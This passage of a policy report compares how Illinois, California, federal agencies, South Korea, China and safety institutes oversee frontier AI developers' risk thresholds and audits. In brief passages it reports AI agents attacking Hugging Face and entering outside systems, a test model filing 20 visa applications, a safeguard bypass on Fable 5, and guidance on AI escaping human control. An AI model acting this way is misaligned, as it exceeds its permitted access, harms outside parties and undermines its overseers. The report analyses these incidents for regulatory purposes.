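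The required contents of an Illinois audit report do not include an opinion on how dangerous a model is. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* suggests a broader review, with auditors "examining model risks and mitigations". One provision gives this reading a little support. A developer may follow a federal rule in place of the Illinois act only if the federal rule requires, among other things, substantially equivalent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". That might imply that Illinois auditors also review risk assessments, but they could do so by checking that the developer carried out the assessment as it promised in its framework.

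A discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also explicitly calls for licensed auditors to assess "the adequacy of the developer's AI framework", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

The auditor has some room for judgment in assessing internal controls. The assessment must cover whether the developer has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its duties, so an auditor could report that the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold answer to the executive responsible for the launch date. The auditor would then be criticizing how the developer makes that decision, but not the level of the threshold.

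The section that the auditor checks also bans false or misleading statements, as California's act does, with the same exception. California's Attorney General would need a subpoena or a whistleblower to see tests that contradict a developer's public claims, whereas the Illinois auditor can routinely ask for them.

### Auditing the rewritten threshold

The hypothetical developer that replaced its biological threshold for helping novices with one for helping experts would probably pass an Illinois audit. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own update procedure, published the new text with a justification within 30 days, tested the model against the new threshold and applied the safeguards that the new text requires. The developer did all of this, so it substantially complied.

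But the auditor would learn more than the public. It could see the tests showing that the model had reached the old threshold, and the date the developer decided to move that threshold. If the developer released the model before the new text took effect, or published a false reason for the change, the auditor could report a deviation.

Even without a deviation, the auditor might mention the change when it describes what it reviewed. The developer could try to redact that passage as a trade secret or a danger to public safety, and a confidentiality agreement could stop the auditor from discussing it elsewhere. The act's whistleblower protections cover a developer's employees who are responsible for critical safety risks, but they don't appear to cover the auditor's staff. Because the audit is annual, the model could have been on sale for most of a year before anyone outside the company read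 about the change.

### California's registered auditors and designated verifiers

Governor Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations", called verifiers here. The Government Operations Agency runs both schemes. The table draws on the texts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

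| | Registered auditors (AB 1405) | Designated verifiers (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Registry by 1 January 2029; from then on, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering | Criteria for designation by 1 January 2028 |
| What they must show the agency | Contact details, any accreditations, their audit procedures and the standards they use | Competence, proposed tests and methods, and information addressing the agency's criteria, including on independence |
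| What they assess | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The risks posed by an AI system or model |
| Must a developer hire one? | No | No |
| Who receives the findings | The developer | The act doesn't specify; the agency and the Legislature get a yearly report on the verifier's methods |
| How they lose their status | The agency may remove them for a violation, after notice and a chance to correct or contest it | Under procedures that the agency must write |

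AB 1405 has more detailed rules on independence than the Illinois act. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work. An individual auditor may not negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit, or work on the audit after holding a relevant post at the developer in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit, but the final act doesn't, so an auditor could begin job talks as soon as the audit is done. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules instead. The agency can add standards for auditors' independence and competence, but this power doesn't extend to developers' thresholds.

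A registered auditor's report must describe whether the developer "has implemented and adhered to internal safety standards and protocols" within the scope of the audit. This is again a review of adherence, and the developer can influence its scope when hiring the auditor. But the auditor must state what it couldn't assess and, where appropriate, suggest a remedy for each deficiency. The act doesn't require the developer to publish the report or send it to the state.

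SB 813 gives verifiers more scope to judge whether a threshold is adequate, because it defines them by their expertise in assessing a model's risks and doesn't mention the developer's framework. A verifier that tested the hypothetical developer's model could report that it gives novices dangerous help, whatever threshold the developer had set. But the developer would have to request the review, and one that has just moved a threshold to meet a launch date seems unlikely to do so.

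The version of SB 813 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined in July would have created a state commission to publish "advanced safety standards", with criteria for judging whether a developer's safeguards were adequate and its remaining level of risk appropriate. Using the standards would have been voluntary, but they would have given verifiers public criteria that no single developer had written. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a seven-member commission couldn't have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as healthcare and cybersecurity. The signed act has neither the commission nor the advanced standards. Instead, the agency will consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and applicants for designation will propose their own methods.

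### The effect of an audit in court

A favourable audit doesn't give a developer immunity in California. If somebody sues over harm from an AI model, SB 813 treats an audit performed under a standard identified through the act as "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The developer could cite the audit as evidence of care, and the person suing could answer that the auditor had only checked compliance with a threshold that was too high.

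The rule covers suits that allege harm, so it probably wouldn't help a developer if the Attorney General sued it under SB 53 merely for breaking its own framework. The rule will also have little effect until the agency identifies some standards. The Illinois act gives audits no special weight in court and doesn't change duties or remedies under other laws.

### Payment and criteria

The main objection to this kind of oversight is that the developer both pays the auditor and writes the criteria. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Even an honest auditor can't correct a weak threshold if its task is only to check whether the developer kept to it.

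Supporters of the Illinois act mostly focus on whether developers keep their safety commitments. Wisor argued that AI companies "grade their own homework" and that an independent auditor would check whether they do what they promised. This is a good reason to have audits, since a developer could otherwise skip promised tests without anyone outside noticing, but it doesn't address developers whose commitments are weak.

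At a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits to audited financial statements, Citizen Portal reports. The comparison helps answer the complaint that developers pay their own auditors, because companies also pay their financial auditors and investors still find the results useful. It is much weaker on the criteria for the audit, because an AI developer can rewrite its thresholds the week before a launch, whereas a company can't change accounting rules before publishing its results.

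In his statement to the committee, McNerney, the sponsor of SB 813, called for standards "created by independent, third-party experts and academics" who could adapt them as the technology changed. His July bill would have partly achieved that, but the signed act has no such standards.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that the Illinois audit is rightly narrow because experts don't yet agree on how to measure a model's safety. It also expects the act to encourage more people to learn how to audit AI developers. Both points are reasonable, but the centre adds that the audits will serve their purpose only if developers publish concrete frameworks. If a framework promises only a "holistic judgment", as OpenAI's does, an auditor can confirm little more than that somebody made a judgment. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that auditors would have to make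 "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, and that complaint would be justified if the frameworks were vague.

Anthropic has proposed changes that would address both parts of the objection. It suggested, in a policy framework quoted in the committee's analysis, that outside evaluators should publish whether they disagree with a developer's assessment of its risks, and that government or pooled funding could keep them financially independent of any one developer. The Illinois act includes neither idea, although Anthropic supported the bill. According to the Daily Herald, the company was among those whose concerns led to late amendments on auditors' qualifications and the contents of audits.

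### Preparations before the first audits

Large developers must file a disclosure statement with Illinois from 1 January 2027, a year before the state's audit duty begins, much as in New York. They must also pay a share of the cost of administering the act from that date. SB 813 takes effect on the same day, but California need not publish its criteria for verifiers until a year later. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405's registry "premature" because auditors lack objective standards. The 2029 start gives California and the auditing profession some time to develop them.

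METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face gives an early idea of the practical difficulties, though it was not an audit under either state's law. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Neither state explicitly forbids auditors to accept such help, and a small nonprofit would struggle to do the same work without it.

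## Other American powers: consumer-protection law, federal agencies and the White House accord

American officials can also act against a developer under laws that don't mention AI. California's suit against OpenAI relies on two such laws. The federal government has others, which Congress wrote to address misleading advertisements and sensitive exports.

### Safety promises as claims to consumers

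The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

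The FTC has long applied this ban to privacy policies, which, like frameworks, companies write themselves. No general federal law requires a company to have a good privacy policy, but the FTC can treat a published policy as a false claim if the company ignores it. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that promises certain filters on any model able to help novices make biological weapons and then sells such a model without them. The FTC presumes that explicit claims matter to buyers, so a developer arguing that nobody picks a chatbot for its biological threshold would have to rebut that presumption.

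Deception law is much less useful against a weak promise. The hypothetical developer that openly replaced its threshold for novices with one for experts has misled nobody, so the FTC would face the same problem as California does under its ban on false statements. The FTC would have to challenge some other claim, such as an advertisement calling the model safe.

The ban on unfair practices could in principle apply to the threshold itself. Whatever the company has said about it, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC could argue that selling this model with ordinary safeguards is unfair. It would have to prove that an attack is likely enough to meet this test, even though that kind of attack may never have happened. It would also have trouble writing the order. In 2018 a federal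 appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the agency had demanded "reasonable" data security without specifying what the company must do. An order to set "adequate" thresholds would be open to the same objection, so the FTC would probably have to choose the threshold for the company.

A settlement might be easier. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of these bans, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company later violates that order. In data-security settlements, companies have accepted regular outside assessments for as long as 20 years. A developer under investigation could agree to similar assessments for its thresholds, much as it could offer commitments to the European Commission.

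### The FTC's inquiry

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The legal basis is the ban described above. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agency is looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. The inquiry also covers METR, which Anthropic and OpenAI have used to analyse incidents involving their agents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

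Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, first reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Infobae reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. With these documents, investigators can compare what a company told customers with what it did, which is how they would build an ordinary deception case. The reported subjects don't include thresholds, but a request for documents on safeguards would probably cover the frameworks that contain them.

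On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, whom it didn't name. By 4 November it had given no date for the testimony and taken no formal action against either company. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that companies must answer for harm their chatbots do, and that logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

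### State suits against OpenAI

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. They allege that OpenAI broke consumer-protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance. Florida had sued in June.

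Most of the allegations concern children, dangerous medical advice and users who planned violence. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), the states also cite cybersecurity incidents involving AI as evidence of how OpenAI manages risk. California's November suit, however, deals much more directly with agents that entered outside systems. In response to the eight states, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving its safeguards. The courts have yet to test the claims.

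The states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values, a demand that goes well beyond advertising. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has its own thresholds for self-improvement. A judge who granted the demand would replace them with a stricter condition and make OpenAI prove that it had met it, which would give the court a regulator's power to approve the development of these models.

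A court seems unlikely to go so far. Judges usually fit an order to the wrongdoing, and the states mainly complain about how OpenAI designed and sold ChatGPT. A judge would also struggle to decide whether a model was aligned with human values, a question that researchers haven't settled. A narrower order against misleading safety claims is more plausible, but OpenAI could comply by changing its claims without changing its thresholds.

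Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won the November elections for attorney general in Iowa and Kansas, two of the eight states that sued. The winners will inherit the suits and could narrow, expand or drop them, though the attorneys general who brought them came from both parties.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The accord is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and sets out four layers of control:

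- controls inside the company that watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers while it trains and runs a model, and that keep the model out of systems it isn't meant to enter
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent board committee that oversees the controls

The external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection systems are "functioning as intended", in the words of Kumari's *US AI accord*. The company decides what it intends, so this is an adherence review, like the one Illinois requires. The companies are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

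The accord has no legal force. ABC News reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called its commitments voluntary and that Trump said it was "morally" binding. Deception law might still give it some effect, because the companies made their promises in public. If a signatory told customers that it followed the accord but never hired an evaluator, the FTC could treat that statement as a false claim.

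On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Clayton also runs its working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Ferguson, who heads the agency best placed to enforce the companies' promises, is another of the force's leaders, so he helps to direct White House policy towards those companies. The force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. At that meeting it agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers, covering subjects including biosecurity and "model control and accountability", but didn't discuss new laws or rules.

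The force has been firmer about incidents. After Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, the force declared that reporting and fixing such incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the government had not said how it would monitor compliance or punish a company that failed to report. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton cited the case as an example of why the force was considering mandatory reporting. Under such a duty, officials would learn when a model had done something alarming, but not necessarily when one had reached a threshold in testing.

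### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The federal government's strongest intervention in a model release came before the accord. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*. The directive applied inside and outside the United States, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company said it therefore had to disable both models "for all our customers". Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

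Export-control law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which would explain why the directive applied to employees. The government gave no details of its concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company described the issue as narrow (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*).

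Anthropic had decided that its safeguards were good enough for a release, and the Commerce Department's order in effect overruled that decision within days. None of the state laws gives an official that power. The department didn't declare any of Anthropic's thresholds too high. It also didn't have to show that Anthropic had departed from its framework, so rewriting a threshold wouldn't protect a developer from a similar order.

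Export control is an odd tool for this purpose, though, because it restricts foreigners' access to a technology. If the department used it against the hypothetical developer's model, an American novice could lawfully keep getting help with biological weapons, provided the developer could verify its customers' nationality. Fable 5 went offline for everyone because Anthropic saw no other way to comply immediately. The process was also abrupt. Anthropic received its directive at 5:21 one afternoon and disabled the models that night, whereas the European Commission must give a company at least three weeks to reply before fining it. Speed is useful if a model is dangerous, but officials who don't publish a reason or a standard give other developers no guidance for setting their own thresholds.

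In June, the administration had also set up a voluntary process through which the government can examine frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring read the accord, which emphasizes companies policing themselves, as a move in the opposite direction.

### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. It hasn't done so for frontier AI, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Since then the administration has tried to limit state laws without new legislation, and members of the House have drafted several versions of a bill to limit them.

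| Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | A Justice Department task force challenges them in court; states with "onerous" laws lose some federal broadband money | No court ruling |
| FTC's proposed policy statement, July 2026 | Declares some of them overridden where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme | Proposal only |
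| Great American AI Act, a House draft | Freezes them for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Bars "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | One sponsor is rewriting it |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November 2026 | Leaves more protective state laws in place and overrides weaker ones | Outline published, but no full text |

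An executive order can direct federal lawyers and attach some conditions to federal money, but it can't repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the FTC can't override state laws either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Political pressure has achieved more than the legal theories. Colorado replaced its AI Act after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued, before any court had ruled, and EPIC complains that the new version lacks important safety and testing requirements. A Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans, as California does, died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called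 His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. If the White House fights a bill about publishing plans, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, a state that wanted to review whether thresholds are adequate could expect at least as much resistance.

The FRONTIER Act matters most for the laws in California, New York and Illinois, because it covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations and its three protected areas are roughly what those laws regulate. Much depends on what "new" means. If it means obligations added after the federal act passes, existing duties to publish a framework would survive, but New York's office might no longer be able to make rules on what developers must explain about their thresholds. If it means any duty beyond the federal ones, the existing laws would be at risk too. On either reading, the July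 bill preserves generally applicable law, so attorneys general could still sue over deceptive safety claims.

Under the November revision, which Representative Lori Trahan outlined without her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, states could regulate more strictly than Congress. A state law that let officials reject an inadequate threshold would presumably count as more protective and remain in force. Courts would have to decide harder cases, such as a state law that was stricter than the federal act on thresholds but weaker on audits. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wants a single national standard instead. He warned at a December debate that differing state requirements could complicate compliance for companies operating nationwide (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

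The elections improved the revised bill's prospects in the House, where Democrats will hold a majority of at least 259 to 173. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the number normally needed to end debate on a bill. Trump could also veto whatever passed. Broad pre-emption now looks unlikely in the next Congress. Without Republican support, a federal law that gives anyone authority over thresholds also looks unlikely.

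## South Korea and China: corrective orders and filing before release

South Korea's science ministry can order an AI company to correct a breach of its safety duties, and China's internet regulator can block a chatbot's public release until the regulator is satisfied with the chatbot's answers. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois grant neither power. But South Korea and China didn't design these powers with developers' own thresholds in mind.

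### Which models the Korean act covers

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 places safety duties on companies responsible for what the government calls high-performance AI. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* lists three conditions a model must meet to qualify: at least 10^26 training operations, cutting-edge technology, and a risk of broadly and significantly affecting people's fundamental rights. The compute threshold is the same as California's and ten times the EU's.

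By the day the act took effect, the government had acknowledged that no model, Korean or foreign, yet met the criteria (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Officials described the act's safety duties for frontier AI as a world first, although California's act had taken effect three weeks earlier and the EU's duties the previous August.

Under the third condition, a developer could argue that the act doesn't apply because its model falls below the developer's own thresholds and so poses no widespread risk. If the Ministry of Science and ICT accepted that argument, a developer could escape the duties by raising its thresholds. The ministry would do better to judge for itself whether a model meets the condition.

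The ministry is still working out the details of Article 32. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI, commented in August on a draft notice that would implement the article. Under the draft, fine-tuning counts towards the compute total, and a company that substantially modifies another developer's model, and so brings it within the act, takes on all the safety duties. BSA objected that such a company can't see the original developer's training data or test results. It also asked the ministry to postpone the notice because a working group set up in March was reviewing the act, including whether compute is still a suitable criterion.

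### What a developer must submit

Article 32 requires the company to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life, to set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the minister. It doesn't require a framework like California's, with thresholds the company chooses in advance, though a developer that already has one would presumably use it to explain its risk assessment.

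The ministry's notice is to set out how companies should do all this. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) describes an early version, which came with guidelines on documenting the work, supplying evidence and submitting the results. The guidelines drew on EU and American standards so that international companies wouldn't face wholly different requirements. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the guidelines are non-binding, whereas the notice specifies how companies must comply.

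The August draft adds a duty to report incidents in three stages. The first report is due within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a much shorter deadline than California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours. The second, on the initial response, is due within seven days of the first report. The third, on the cause, the harm and the plan to prevent a recurrence, is due within 15 days of the first report.

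BSA objects to the definition of an incident, which includes any case in which "a risk is actually realized". A company that lists many risks would have more to report, so it might choose to assess fewer. BSA has an interest in lighter reporting, but the problem is real. The ministry could largely avoid it by defining incidents by the harm done, as BSA suggests.

### Inspections, orders and fines

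DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains that the minister can conduct fact-finding inspections and issue suspension or corrective orders. Article 40 lets the ministry demand documents and send officials to a company's premises when it suspects a breach or receives a complaint. In its December 2025 submission, BSA asked for clearer triggers and court approval before inspections, and argued that a complaint alone shouldn't be enough.

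If the ministry finds a violation of the act, Article 40 lets it order the company to stop or correct the violation. The ministry would first have to explain which duty the company had failed to perform. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* describes a broader power to suspend a service whenever the ministry judges a system to be a safety threat, but Article 40 requires a breach of the act.

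The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), about 0.004% of annual revenue for the smallest company that California treats as large. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, the ministry can impose it for failing to give users the required notice, failing to appoint a Korean representative, or disobeying a corrective order. A breach of Article 32 isn't on that list, so a developer that skipped its risk assessment would be fined only if it then disobeyed an order to carry one out. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) describes the same sequence for "high-impact" AI, the act's separate category for uses such as hiring and medical devices.

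Even that fine doesn't apply yet. Before the act took effect, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year for fines. According to AlgeriaTech, the grace period ends on 22 January 2027, but the government can carry out inspections and issue orders in the meantime. A developer that defied an order in December 2026 would therefore not face a fine, though it could damage its reputation in South Korea and its relations with the government.

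On paper, the ministry's power to order corrections is better suited to the problem than the European Commission's powers, because the Commission can't directly order compliance with the article on systemic risk. The Commission's advantage is that it can fine a large company up to 3% of its turnover for ignoring the orders it can give.

BSA's August submission discusses Article 32 at length but mentions no investigation or order under it. The ministry was still consulting on what compliance would involve, so accusing anyone of a breach then would have been awkward.

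### Whether the ministry may judge the criteria

The act doesn't expressly allow the ministry to reject a developer's risk criteria, but it also doesn't leave the criteria to the developer, as California's act does. Whether the ministry can reject them depends on what it means to "mitigate" a risk.

If mitigation means carrying out a recognised process, the ministry can check only that the company looked for risks, assessed them, acted on them and submitted the results. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, criticised this sort of approach in the act as "process-heavy reporting rather than performance-based oversight". ITIF was mainly worried about the burden on companies. But performance-based oversight would require officials to decide what performance is good enough, which might give them more power over developers' criteria than ITIF's complaint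 suggests.

If mitigation means reducing the risk to a tolerable level, the ministry must be able to decide when a company hasn't reduced it enough. The August draft slightly supports this reading, since it defines risk by the likelihood and severity of harm to a person's life, body or fundamental rights. In its 2025 draft guidelines on high-impact AI, the ministry also tells companies to reduce risks "to an acceptable level", although those guidelines concern a different part of the act.

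The second reading seems better for a plainly dangerous model, because a company that has identified a grave risk and done almost nothing about it has hardly mitigated it. In a closer dispute, the ministry would need a standard for the maximum level of danger allowed. It could try to set one in the notice, but Article 32 delegates the methods of compliance, and a developer could argue that such a limit isn't a method.

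If South Korea's act covered its model, the hypothetical developer would gain less from rewriting its biological threshold than it would in California. Its tests have identified a risk to people's lives, and Article 32 requires the developer to mitigate that risk whatever its framework now says. The ministry could inspect the tests, find ordinary safeguards inadequate, and order stronger ones without ruling on the threshold.

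The developer could answer that ordinary safeguards are mitigation, and that neither the act nor the decree specifies how much mitigation is required. None of the article titles in the official list of the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) concerns approving a model before release, so the developer could release its model before making this argument. If it lost and still refused to comply, it would owe about $20,000.

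### Filing a generative AI service in China

China's regulator acts before a generative AI service launches, mainly under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. Under Article 17, providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if their services have "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society. In practice, this includes general-purpose chatbots.

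An earlier draft required the assessment before a provider offered the service to the public. The final text omits the word "before", but the CAC has applied the rule that way. Although filing normally means notifying an authority, in China it works as an approval power, because a company can't lawfully open a public chatbot until the authorities have accepted its filing.

The company applies to the CAC's provincial office with its own security assessment, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials read the documents and test the model. If they are satisfied, they forward the application to the national office. If not, they can return it for changes, and the company retrains or filters the model and resubmits. The Measures set no deadline for a decision and don't list grounds for refusal, so a company may find it hard to tell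 whether its application is delayed or has been rejected.

The authorities can warn a company that launches without completing the process and order it to correct the breach. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. They can also inspect services after launch, and the provider must then explain its training data and algorithm and provide technical help.

### What the officials test

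In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document that shows what an applicant has to prove. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the document in November 2025 and follows much the same scheme.

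The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. It tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it shouldn't. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and may refuse no more than 5% of a sample from the second. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics, history or religion.

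Unlike Europe or the American states, China has set numerical pass marks that developers can't change. However, these measure the service's outputs, so a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuses would do as well as one with no knowledge of chemistry. A capability threshold is meant to distinguish those two models, because users may get around the first one's refusals.

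### Dangerous capabilities in Chinese standards

The 2024 document mentions such dangers in a general passage outside the numbered tests. Under it, providers should watch for long-term risks, be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and pay attention to whether AI could be used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The document gives no method for measuring these abilities and no level at which a company must act.

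The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 and other bodies published under the CAC's guidance in September 2025, goes further by covering the loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and the possibility that AI escapes human control. It also proposes grading risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. An official who thought a model too dangerous could cite the framework, but it is guidance, so departing from it doesn't by itself break the law.

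In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety consultancy Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western company's framework. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It is also voluntary, and none of these documents requires a developer to write its own thresholds or provides for the CAC to review them.

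A clause in China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring, assessment and supervision of AI risks. The clause could support binding rules on dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't contain any.

### Filings, refusals and the rewritten threshold

The CAC uses its power routinely. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023, two weeks after the Measures took effect, and by the end of March 2025 the authorities had accepted 346 services. In a campaign against misuse of AI that spring, the CAC said it had acted against more than 3,500 products, including some that hadn't gone through the required procedures.

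The published lists name the services that completed the filing but omit those that officials rejected or sent back. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the lists whether the CAC has ever stopped a model because it could help someone make a weapon, rather than because of its output about the Communist Party.

If the hypothetical developer wanted to offer its new model to the Chinese public, moving its biological threshold would make little difference, because officials would test the service's answers under either version. They might well ask for instructions for making a pathogen, since the list of risks includes content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism. The developer could pass by training the model to refuse, but a novice who later got around the refusals would get the same help as before.

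If the officials knew about the danger, they could hold back the filing until the developer added stronger safeguards. They wouldn't have to prove that the developer had broken its framework or wait for someone to be harmed. But the ordinary test questions wouldn't reveal how much the model would help a novice if its refusals were switched off, and the filing rules don't require the developer to disclose that it has moved a threshold.

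An update to a chatbot already on the market might get even less attention. China's 2018 rules require a new security assessment when a change in technology significantly alters a service's capacity to influence public opinion or mobilise people, and an update that makes a chatbot better at biology doesn't obviously do that.

The Measures also don't cover research, or services that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A developer could use a model internally or sell access only to users abroad without filing it. Publishing the weights for download, as several Chinese developers do, is probably outside the rules until somebody builds a public service on them.

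## Government AI safety institutes: influence without legal power

Britain has no law like those that Europe, California and South Korea apply to frontier developers. Its AI Security Institute, a research body inside the science ministry, tests many frontier models before their release. The American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither body can make a developer hand over a model, strengthen a safeguard or lower a threshold. Developers have still changed safeguards because of what these testers found, in one case within a day.

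### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework by early 2025 setting the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep risks below those thresholds.

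The companies also agreed to take input on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". A company can therefore decide that input isn't appropriate, or ask for it and then ignore it. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so the British institute has no special claim to be consulted.

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces the full text, which adds that companies should share with trusted actors, again including home governments, details they can't publish. They should also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help judge whether a framework is adequate and whether the company follows it, so a company could meet this commitment by saying that outsiders have no role in either judgment.

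No government can penalise a company for breaking these commitments. METR's comparison lists only twelve companies with a published framework, so several signatories seem to have missed the deadline without consequence.

### How the institutes get access

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, how fast AI was advancing (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)). By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, all with their developers' voluntary collaboration, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

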